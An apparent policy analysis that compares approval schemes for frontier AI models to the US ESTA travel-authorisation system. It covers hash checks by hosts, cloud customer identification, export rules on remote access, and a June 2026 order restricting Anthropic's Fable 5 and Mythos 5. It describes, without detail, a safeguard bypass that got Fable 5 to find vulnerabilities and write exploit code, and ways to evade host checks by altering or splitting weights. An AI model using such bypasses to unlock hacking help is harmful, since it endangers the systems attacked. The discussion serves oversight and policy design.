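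The Center also argues that American developers would bear the burden while people could still download foreign open-weight models. The August framework supports this point, since companies with closed models are asked to wait and those that publish their weights are not. The objection's strength depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. If they trail by six months, a one-month review might still give hospitals and banks time to repair flaws before an equally capable model became available to everyone. The review would protect them less once several models had the same ability.

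The Center instead proposes giving CAISI more money and repairing insecure software directly. Supporters of advance testing also want this, and it could be done alongside testing. The two sides disagree about whether a developer should have to wait while the repairs are made before releasing a model.

### How voluntary is the American scheme?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the US already has a de facto licensing system. It cites the export controls on Anthropic's models, the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later and the secret framework. In its view, the administration now decides, without a law from Congress, what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would take a request seriously even if it had a legal right to refuse.

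The administration says developers take part by choice. The order expressly disclaims a licensing requirement. While officials were still drafting it, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as quoted by the Center for Data Innovation. Asked about the framework in September, a White House official told Axios only that work with the industry was continuing.

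Both descriptions fit the known facts about GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited its preview because the government asked, though no law required it to. A clearer test would be whether a developer could decline such a request and release its model on schedule without punishment. China's system suggests that the legal label may be a poor guide. A filing rule there became an approval rule in practice once companies found they could not safely launch without a filing number.

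The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. This would help the government act lawfully against a dangerous model and make it harder for it to favour one company over another. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are close to that design. They would come with written reasons, which OpenAI's customers never received in the summer of 2026.

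## Who checks at the point of departure: airlines, cloud companies and model hosts

American and European rules on releasing AI models put most of their duties on the developer. ESTA also gives a duty to a third party, the airline, which takes no part in CBP's decision but can lose money if it lets someone board without authorisation. An AI scheme could likewise require the companies that run or distribute models to check first that each model has been approved.

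### How airlines came to check ESTA

An airline only has to confirm that a passenger has an approved ESTA and that her passport matches the one on the application. It doesn't have to judge whether she is dangerous.

The government can make carriers check for ESTA approval because visitors who come by air or sea can use the VWP only if their carrier has signed an agreement with the government. There are far fewer carriers than the millions of passengers, and the carriers want to keep flying to the United States. In 2010, DHS could fine a carrier $3,300 for each VWP passenger it boarded without an approved application. DHS could also end the agreement, which would stop the carrier from bringing any VWP visitors.

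DHS introduced the duty in stages, and GAO reported how the carriers responded:

| Year | Carriers' duty to check | VWP passengers boarded with verified approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Voluntary | 5.4% |
| 2009 | Compulsory from 12 January, without fines | 88% |
| 2010 | Fines possible from 20 March | Almost 98% |

Most of the rise came before DHS was prepared to fine anyone. In 2008 carriers were still changing their computer systems to receive passengers' ESTA status, and many travellers had not heard of the requirement. Most airline officials GAO interviewed thought the timetable reasonable, though some complained about paying for another system change. From September 2010 to January 2011, carriers verified more than 99% of passengers every month.

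In 2010, carriers boarded 364,086 people without verified approval. Of these, 363,438 had no application on record, and DHS had refused the other 648. By January 2011, DHS had imposed fines of $3,300 each for five passengers. The total was $16,500, or less than five cents for each person boarded without verified approval. The airlines were not always at fault, because DHS let them board some passengers when its system was down, though it did not know how many. Carriers evidently had reasons to comply other than the fines they paid, perhaps including the threat of losing their status.

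Border officers were also lenient, admitting about 180 people a day who had arrived without ESTA approval. They did not usually turn someone away for that reason alone. DHS didn't track how many of these people it had earlier refused, so it could not tell whether ESTA had wrongly refused harmless people or airlines had let dangerous ones through. Neither DHS nor the airlines counted the passengers whom airlines stopped from boarding. An AI authority could avoid these gaps in its records by requiring hosts to report each unapproved model they rejected or ran by mistake.

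### A boarding check for weights

A model has no passport, but a host could recognise approved weights by their hash, the short code calculated from the file. The check would have four steps:

1. The authority calculates the hash of the exact file it approved and signs it digitally, using a secret key that only the authority holds.
2. It publishes the signed hash.
3. Before running or distributing the model, the host calculates the hash of its own copy.
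4. The host compares the two hashes and uses the authority's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.

The chip in a modern passport carries a digital signature, which border officers can use to confirm that nobody has altered the traveller's details. A host could check a model in the same way, without understanding how the model works or sending its weights to the government.

Harmless changes to a model also produce a new hash. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, so that it needs fewer chips, and many customers train models further on their own data. The authority could sign the common compressed versions when it approved the model, but it could hardly sign every customer's version. Some customers could keep their changes in a small separate file and leave the approved weights untouched. The host could then verify the main file, but it would still need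 a rule for the small one, because those changes might weaken the model's safeguards.

A host could check files against a list of refused models or a list of approved ones. A list of refused models would be easy to evade, because a user could change a file's hash by changing one number in the weights. ESTA checks for approval instead, so a traveller without one on record can't board. But a host that rejected every file without a signed hash would also reject thousands of small models that never needed approval. It would have to work out whether an unlisted file was a frontier model. The file's size is a rough guide, but most current laws define frontier models by the computing used to train them, which a host can't determine from the finished weights.

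### The developer's own service

A developer that runs its own hosted service can check more than any other gatekeeper because it knows which weights it has loaded, which tools and safeguards surround them, and who its customers are. In June 2026 Anthropic acted as the carrier itself when it cut off access to two models after the Commerce Department's letter.

The weakness is that the developer would be checking its own permission, as if the traveller also staffed the boarding gate. Its customers see only the model's answers, so they cannot calculate the hash. A developer could get one version approved and then run another, perhaps only because an engineer loaded the wrong file. To detect this, the authority would need an independent party with access to the computers, such as an auditor or the cloud company that runs them.

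The developer also cannot check copies it doesn't control. If it licenses the weights to other hosts, those hosts need their own duty to check, and anyone who steals the weights can run them without going through the developer.

### What a cloud company can see

How much a cloud company knows about a model depends on the service it sells. Export-control proposals in Congress distinguish three kinds:

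- **Infrastructure:** The customer rents computers and installs its own software. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it doesn't normally inspect their files.
- **Platform:** The cloud company also supplies the tools for training or running a model. If it loads the weights itself, it can calculate their hash.
- **Software:** The customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot, and the provider chooses the model and handles each request.

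Checking hashes would therefore be fairly easy on a platform. On rented infrastructure, the cloud company could require customers to declare which models they run, but some would lie. Some newer chips can issue a signed record of the software loaded onto them, which could in principle include the hash of the weights, but only if the software were set up to report it.

A customer could also move to a cloud company in another country. The United States tried to deal with this problem in November 2026, although its rule concerns chips and customers rather than approved models.

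### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS had held since January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. It also held that foreigners could use software on an American server without this counting as an export, provided they didn't download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that the chips Chinese companies reportedly rent through the cloud could raise China's access to advanced computing by about 60% in 2026.

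Under the new rule, a supplier must get a licence if it knows its chips will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends this duty to the data centre's owner or operator if the centre takes on such customers later, even if the owner or operator had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

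"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips.

Like an airline, a data centre has to check its customers before giving them access. But an airline can check CBP's system to see whether a passenger has approval, while a data centre has to find out for itself who ultimately owns its customer. It cannot avoid asking, because the rule requires thorough checks on customers and "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true.

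The rule also checks the wrong thing for an approval scheme, because it applies regardless of which model is running. A German company could use any number of chips to run a model that no government had examined. The rule tightens US control of computing power, but as Morrison Foerster points out, it also formally removes the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

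Some customers may avoid the rule by spreading the computing power they rent across several data centres, so that they stay under the threshold in each. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning that they share work and data and operate as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A company would find it hard to train a frontier model across unconnected sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished one.

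BIS has some leverage over foreign data centres because their operators want American chips. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. In the five countries where chip exports now generally need a licence, American companies are exempt only if their suppliers file regular reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

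A separate January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain chips to China includes a check more like the one an airline makes at the boarding gate. Under it, BIS requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that the chips match the licence application. The applicant must also show that the buyer will screen its customers, and must list remote users from China and seven other places. The laboratory can test the chips, but it has no way to test what remote users will do with them.

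### Identity checks at cloud companies

A cloud company needs to know who its customers are before it can apply any rule about them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report certain large AI training runs. The department would be able to exempt some providers and ban or restrict customers from particular places, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

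In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compare these checks to those banks carry out. They also point out that the proposal defined infrastructure broadly. The definition included proxy services and the systems that translate website names into network addresses, neither of which is normally used to train AI models, so the duty would have fallen on many companies with little to report.

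The proposal would have given companies a year after a final rule to set up their checks. No final rule appears to have followed, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalised. If the rule took effect, the government would learn who was training a large model, but the rule would not stop a customer from running an unapproved one.

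On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would broaden BIS's powers by letting it require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

The House and Senate versions would create different gatekeepers. The Senate text covers only rented infrastructure, so a company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform. IAPS therefore recommends adding such platforms. The House text appears to cover finished software as well, which could give BIS clear authority over who may use American models online.

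It is uncertain whether BIS has that authority now. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic applied to moving the models out of the United States by any means. IAPS considers it unclear whether this includes a foreigner using a hosted model whose weights never leave an American data centre. Anthropic cut off that use anyway, but another company might challenge such an order in court. A law requiring hosts to check models would need to cover remote use explicitly.

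### Sites that publish weights, and app stores

A website that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face, can see the file and the account that uploaded it. It could calculate the file's hash automatically and refuse to publish any file above a certain size without an approval. This check would come at the last moment when refusal could still prevent copies from spreading.

The uploader could respond by publishing on a foreign site or through a peer-to-peer network, in which users send files directly to one another. No company runs such a network the way an airline runs a flight, so the authority might have nobody to fine. An uploader could also compress the weights to get below the size limit, or split them among several files. The site could check for splitting by adding up the sizes of related files, but it would need to recognise that they belonged together.

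App stores know less about the model. They can inspect an app and identify its publisher, but the model usually runs on a remote server. A store could ask the publisher for an approval number, much as China requires apps to display the filing number of the model they use. But the publisher could later switch the app to a different model without submitting an update. The store could verify the weights only if they came inside the app, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be a frontier model.

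An app store would be a poor place for the main check because many users never go through one. They open a website, or their employer connects its own software directly to the developer's service. App stores would still be useful for removing an unapproved consumer product once it is discovered.

### When a carrier check works

A carrier check suits hosted frontier models best, because running one for millions of customers takes so many advanced chips that relatively few companies can do it. An authority could give those companies a service that returned a yes or no for each hash, and fine them for running a frontier model that hadn't received a yes. A host that made the check in good faith should not be liable if the authority had approved a dangerous model by mistake, just as an airline isn't responsible for CBP's decision.

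All the large hosts would need the same duty to check models. If one did not check, developers with unapproved models would use it. That host might be in another country, and the authority would then need that country's help or some control over the host's supply of chips. The VWP avoids this gap among airlines because visitors who fly must use a carrier that has signed the program's agreement.

The check fails when someone runs downloaded weights on private hardware. A single server with eight H100 chips can run many large open-weight models, at least in compressed form, and has only about 1% of the computing power needed to trigger the November rule. There is no host to calculate a hash, and the company that sold the chips cannot tell which model the owner will load.

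Some travellers arrive without a carrier. A German who drives across the border from Canada still has to pass a US officer, but a model on a private server faces no equivalent check. If she sails to Florida in her own yacht, she needs a visa, and therefore a fuller examination before she leaves, because the VWP covers arrivals by sea only on carriers that have signed the agreement. An AI authority could make the same distinction by offering quick approval only to models that stay with liable hosts and requiring a full review before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights.

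## Screening users by nationality or by a list of trusted organisations

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, but not Americans, from using two of its hosted models. An airline can check a passenger's nationality in her passport, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and is probably the best evidence so far on whether an AI company could screen its users as an airline screens travellers.

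### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for general use, so it added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

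Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents.

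Anthropic received the order on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that night. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The order was written as an export control, and Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. That may have suited the government. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks. An American hacker could threaten those systems as easily as a foreign one, but the order as written would not have stopped him from using Fable 5.

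### What the government and Anthropic said

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that people who got past the safeguards could use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

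The official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. The administration also says Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) repeats this account. Both accounts could be accurate if officials asked for a pause without describing the danger.

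Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had heard of only a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said testers inside and outside the company, including US and British government staff, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

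Anthropic then tried Amazon's examples on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and one harmless bypass is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Officials had to judge within days what else the technique might get the model to do, while the model was already on sale.

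Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This assessment is hard to reconcile with a recall over weak safeguards, although CAISI may have reached it only after the order.

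### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

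Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

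The government thus obtained a change to the safeguards, which protects against misuse by both Americans and foreigners. Nobody had found a way to tell the two apart. Unless AI companies have since built one, another letter like the first would probably have the same effect.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights can stay in an American data centre while only the answer crosses the border. Whether this counts as exporting the model is disputed. If the user is a foreigner in Boston, nothing crosses a border, and the government must rely on the deemed export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code.

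The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies three opinions that weighed against applying export controls. The first exempted rented computing power (BIS, 2009). The bureau reasoned that the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology, so the provider need not ask about nationality. The exemption did not cover a company that knows its service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. A 2011 opinion, which Learn Export Compliance summarises, concluded that when foreign technicians maintain cloud servers, their work does not count as a deemed export of the customers' data on those servers.

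The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the most relevant to hosted AI models because it dealt with foreigners using software on an American server. It found no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology". US export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an AI model's answer could be technology if, for example, it gave the details needed to build a controlled machine.

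Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes a version of this theory to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, but argues that it does not fit the order because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The essay notes that users never see a model's weights or source code, and that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

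Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that version inside the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is good as long as both methods are slow and unreliable. If distillation cheaply recovers a large share of a model's ability, Commerce's argument is stronger.

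The essay suggests that Anthropic could also defend itself by citing the rules' exemption for software already widely available to the public. This defence is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because Anthropic would be claiming both that it had published Fable 5 and that its users had never received it.

Mayer Brown asks whether export law covers AI models at all. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but that word has been there since at least 1996.

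The legal basis was also unusual. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave him factual grounds to worry about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in every country. The form of the order was more familiar, as Commerce fairly regularly writes privately to American companies to require licences for particular exports, such as chips for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

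Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. A worldwide restriction can therefore need the agreement of fewer departments than one company's licence application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

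### Where the law stands now

The Next Web (2026) reported that an Anthropic customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June, while the order was still in force, and asked a judge to cancel it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion had employees in Canada and said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, and that it had a contractual right to build the platform on the model. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law and that the model was "informational material", a category that Congress has protected from economic sanctions.

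Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. As a result, the court may never decide whether hosted use is an export.

BIS still had its three opinions on its website at the end of June. Its November rule on data centres narrowed them, but Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule did not entirely overturn them. The rule controls chips, so it does not require a licence when a French student asks a model on an American server a question.

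The bill that would give BIS clearer authority is still waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, weeks before it would lapse, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House-passed text, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. That would include the foreigner in Boston if the server were in Virginia. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

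The definition includes access that results from negligence, so a provider that made no effort to identify its users might face civil penalties. The bill expressly leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. It does not explain how a provider should find out which users are foreign.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. The bill is modest evidence of that, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Kessler still claims the power, and told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. A company that received a similar letter could have a good legal case, but it would risk criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and lost.

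### What shows a user's nationality

The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded to the order by advising AI companies to consider whether they need controls on their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Most of what a provider already knows about its users would be little help in establishing their nationality.

| Evidence | What it shows | Why it may mislead |
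|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | The user may be abroad, or may route the connection through another country |
| Payment card | Which bank issued the card | Banks serve foreign residents, and employers pay for their staff |
| Account details | What the user typed | Nobody has checked them |
| Business account | Which organisation pays | Its staff and customers may have any nationality |
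| Passport and a live photograph | Citizenship, and that the holder was present | Somebody else may use the account afterwards |

A passport is good evidence at an airport because the person who shows it is the person who boards. Online, a user could pass a passport check and then share the password, or connect the account to software that forwards other people's questions. The provider could repeat the check periodically, but that would inconvenience every honest user each time.

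Even a genuine passport would not always have shown whether Lutnick's order allowed its holder to use Fable 5. A German with permanent residence in the United States was allowed to use it, but her passport would have identified her as a foreigner. Many Americans have no passport. Anthropic would therefore have needed to accept residence cards, birth certificates and other documents, and to recognise forgeries of each. If it applied for licences, it might also have had to ask when people acquired their citizenships, because the deemed export rule is based on a foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

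People also use Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and companies such as Legion build their own products on it. Anthropic may know that Legion is American without knowing who works there or who its clients are. It could require Legion to screen them, much as the US government relies on airlines to check passengers, but it would then need a way to tell whether Legion had done so.

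### What identity checks cost users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million users each had to spend five minutes photographing a document and their face. That would take about 8.3 million hours in total. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of them, a million people would lose access or have to wait for a member of staff. ESTA imposes a similar burden, but only on people planning a trip that will take days and cost hundreds of dollars. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet is more likely to give up or use another company's model.

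Users would also lose privacy. Anthropic already keeps data on conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has done it some harm with customers. An identity check would let the company attach a legal name to those conversations. The questions people ask an AI model can concern their health, marriage or employer, and are often more revealing than anything on the ESTA form. Anyone who stole the records would also get copies of users' passports.

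Passport checks would cut off some people altogether. A refugee may have no valid passport, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason not to send one to an American company. A provider could reduce the privacy risk by having a separate firm check the document and report only whether the user is eligible. The provider would not need to store the passport, but users would have to trust the firm instead.

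The security benefit would be smaller than these drawbacks might suggest. A foreign intelligence service could pay an American to open an account, or steal a verified one. Nationality is also a poor guide to what an individual intends to do. The travel system uses it only as a first test, but Lutnick's order used it as the only test, so a British hospital's security team and a Russian military hacker faced the same licence requirement.

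A company could avoid most of the burden by checking identity only when a user asks for something dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers already separate out such requests, though they also block some harmless work. Users can get an answer to a blocked request from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A security researcher whose requests were often blocked could choose to prove her identity and receive wider access, while the person with the spreadsheet would never need to. This would resemble the choice between ESTA and a visa, in which only those who need more than the standard permission go through the longer process. However, it would depend on the classifiers catching dangerous requests, which officials doubted in June.

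### Lists of trusted organisations

Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the problem of nationality by approving organisations. Once an organisation was on the list, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic no longer had to separate them from their American colleagues. The organisation vouched for its staff, much as a VWP member country vouches for its passport holders. Employers are well placed to do this because they check identity documents when they hire people and can revoke a login when someone leaves.

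Before the order, Anthropic decided which Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. The letter gave that decision to Lutnick, who reserved the right to change the list "at any time". GPT-5.6 was limited to selected partners from the same day, so officials had some influence over access to the leading models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any user, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic may have valued the government's advice, but it had also just learned what could happen if the government objected.

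Companies and governments are likely to choose different organisations. A company knows which customers have the skill to use a hacking model for defence, but it has commercial reasons to favour large ones. A government may know which power stations or water systems most need protection, and may have intelligence about who would leak the model. But it may also favour its political allies or leave out a company that has criticised it. Lutnick did not use published criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether the list was fair.

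Foreign organisations are the most likely to lose out. Axios reported that the sudden loss of the two models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Under the VWP, a German engineer can apply on her own because her government has already qualified. A German hospital had no comparable way to apply for a place on Lutnick's list and had to rely on Anthropic or the German government to raise its case in Washington.

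A short list can also admit many people. If it named 100 organisations with 10,000 employees each, a million people could use the model, and Anthropic would have checked none of them individually. A single dishonest employee could misuse it. The organisations could limit this risk by giving access only to named members of their security teams. With 20 people in each team, the total would fall to 2,000, which is few enough to check every user thoroughly.

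Lists therefore suit a model such as Mythos 5, which a few specialists need and whose misuse could do serious damage. They are a poor fit for Fable 5, whose users include students, shopkeepers and small firms unknown to officials. A government that wants some control over foreign access to a general product would probably do better to approve the model and its safeguards, and to require proof of identity only from the small group who want those safeguards relaxed.

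## After the decision: expiry, withdrawal and appeal

Lutnick reserved the right to change his list of approved Mythos 5 users at any time. DHS has a similar power over every ESTA. An approval generally lasts two years, but DHS can revoke or shorten it "at any time and for any reason", according to the statute on GovInfo. DHS can also set a different period of up to three years for a particular country by regulation.

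### What follows an ESTA approval

While an approval lasts, the ESTA system checks the traveller's details against security databases every day, according to the Congressional Research Service. If new information counts against her, DHS can revoke the approval before her next trip. The government doesn't continuously re-check people with ordinary visitor visas, which are harder to get and often last ten years, though it does screen them each time they arrive.

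Travellers have to apply again after certain changes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Implementation of the Electronic System for Travel Authorization* (2022) lists a new passport, a change of name, gender or citizenship, and a change in the facts behind any yes-or-no answer on the form. An airline will notice a new passport because its number doesn't match the approval, but a recent arrest abroad may go unnoticed unless the traveller reports it or another government shares the record.

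Revocation can be abrupt. *Agencies step in at the 11th hour to save holidays* (Noakes, 2025) reports that clients of two Scottish travel agencies lost their ESTAs without explanation shortly before they were due to fly.

### The visa as a second route

Congress has barred the courts from reviewing ESTA decisions. Someone refused because of a criminal record, for example, can dispute the decision only by applying for a visa. The ESTA refusal doesn't count as a finding that she is ineligible for a visa. A consular officer can ask her about an old arrest and read the court papers, so the visa decision rests on better evidence than the ESTA decision.

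In 2022 CBP estimated that getting a visa cost a traveller about $302, counting a $160 fee, $40 for photographs and other expenses, and five hours of the traveller's time. If all 77,132 ESTA refusals up to December 2010 had been mistakes and every refused applicant had then obtained a visa at that price, the total cost would have been about $23 million, or 81 cents for each of the 28.6 million applications. This leaves out missed weddings and cancelled meetings, but it shows why the government can accept a quick check that sometimes refuses harmless people.

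The second route is much less useful to a traveller if DHS revokes her approval a few days before her flight, because she may not get an interview in time.

DHS must also report to Congress each year on how many people were refused authorisation or had it revoked, and how many of them it considered a threat to national security. Legislators can use those figures to spot a sudden rise in refusals, but not to correct individual mistakes.

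### When a hosted model's approval should end

An authority that approved hosted models could adapt most of the events that end an ESTA.

| What ends an ESTA or requires a new one | Counterpart for a hosted model | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years pass | A set period passes | The authority |
| New passport | New weights | The developer, or a host that compares hashes |
| New citizenship | New owner of the developer | The developer |
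| A changed answer on the form | New tools or weaker safeguards | The developer, or its customers |
| New information in a database | A newly found way round the safeguards | Outside researchers, customers or the developer |

Two years would be a long time for a frontier model. AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network about three months after OpenAI published the model's system card. Testers can learn new things to look for while a model's weights stay the same, so before renewing an approval, the authority should run its newest tests as well as check that the hash matches. It might approve a model with unfamiliar abilities for six months at first and allow longer periods later, particularly if software companies had by then fixed the flaws the model could find.

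The developer would need a fresh decision for new weights or new tools, through either the quick lane or a full review. Customers can also connect a hosted model to their own tools. The authority could hardly review every connection, but it could approve a model for certain kinds of tool, such as those that search documents, and require separate approval for others, such as those that run commands on outside computers. The provider could help enforce this, since customers' requests usually include descriptions of the tools the model may use.

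Withdrawal is hardest to decide when someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards. If any bypass ended an approval, few approvals would last long, so the authority would have to judge how much harm each bypass made possible. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute disagreed about this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic described a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about. A rule written in advance could base the decision on whether the bypass gave users help they couldn't get from other available models, and whether the developer could block it within days.

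The authority would also depend on others to report problems. Officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly learned of the Fable 5 bypass from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had good access to the model and no obvious reason to want it banned. The next report might come from a competitor that would benefit from a ban, so the authority should reproduce a reported bypass before acting on it, except in an emergency.

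### Switching off a hosted model

To withdraw a hosted model, the provider stops sending users' requests to it. Users then see an error message or get answers from an older model. Any cloud company that offers the model must do the same. This can happen within hours, which is an advantage over open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall.

The provider can also take milder steps, such as disconnecting a tool, tightening a filter, suspending one account or turning away new customers. Under US immigration law, when DHS ends a country's membership of the VWP, visitors who have already entered under the waiver may finish their stay. An AI authority could similarly give existing customers a month to move to another model. That would be sensible if a developer had missed a renewal date, but if the model was helping people hack into hospitals, the attackers would also keep their access for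 another month.

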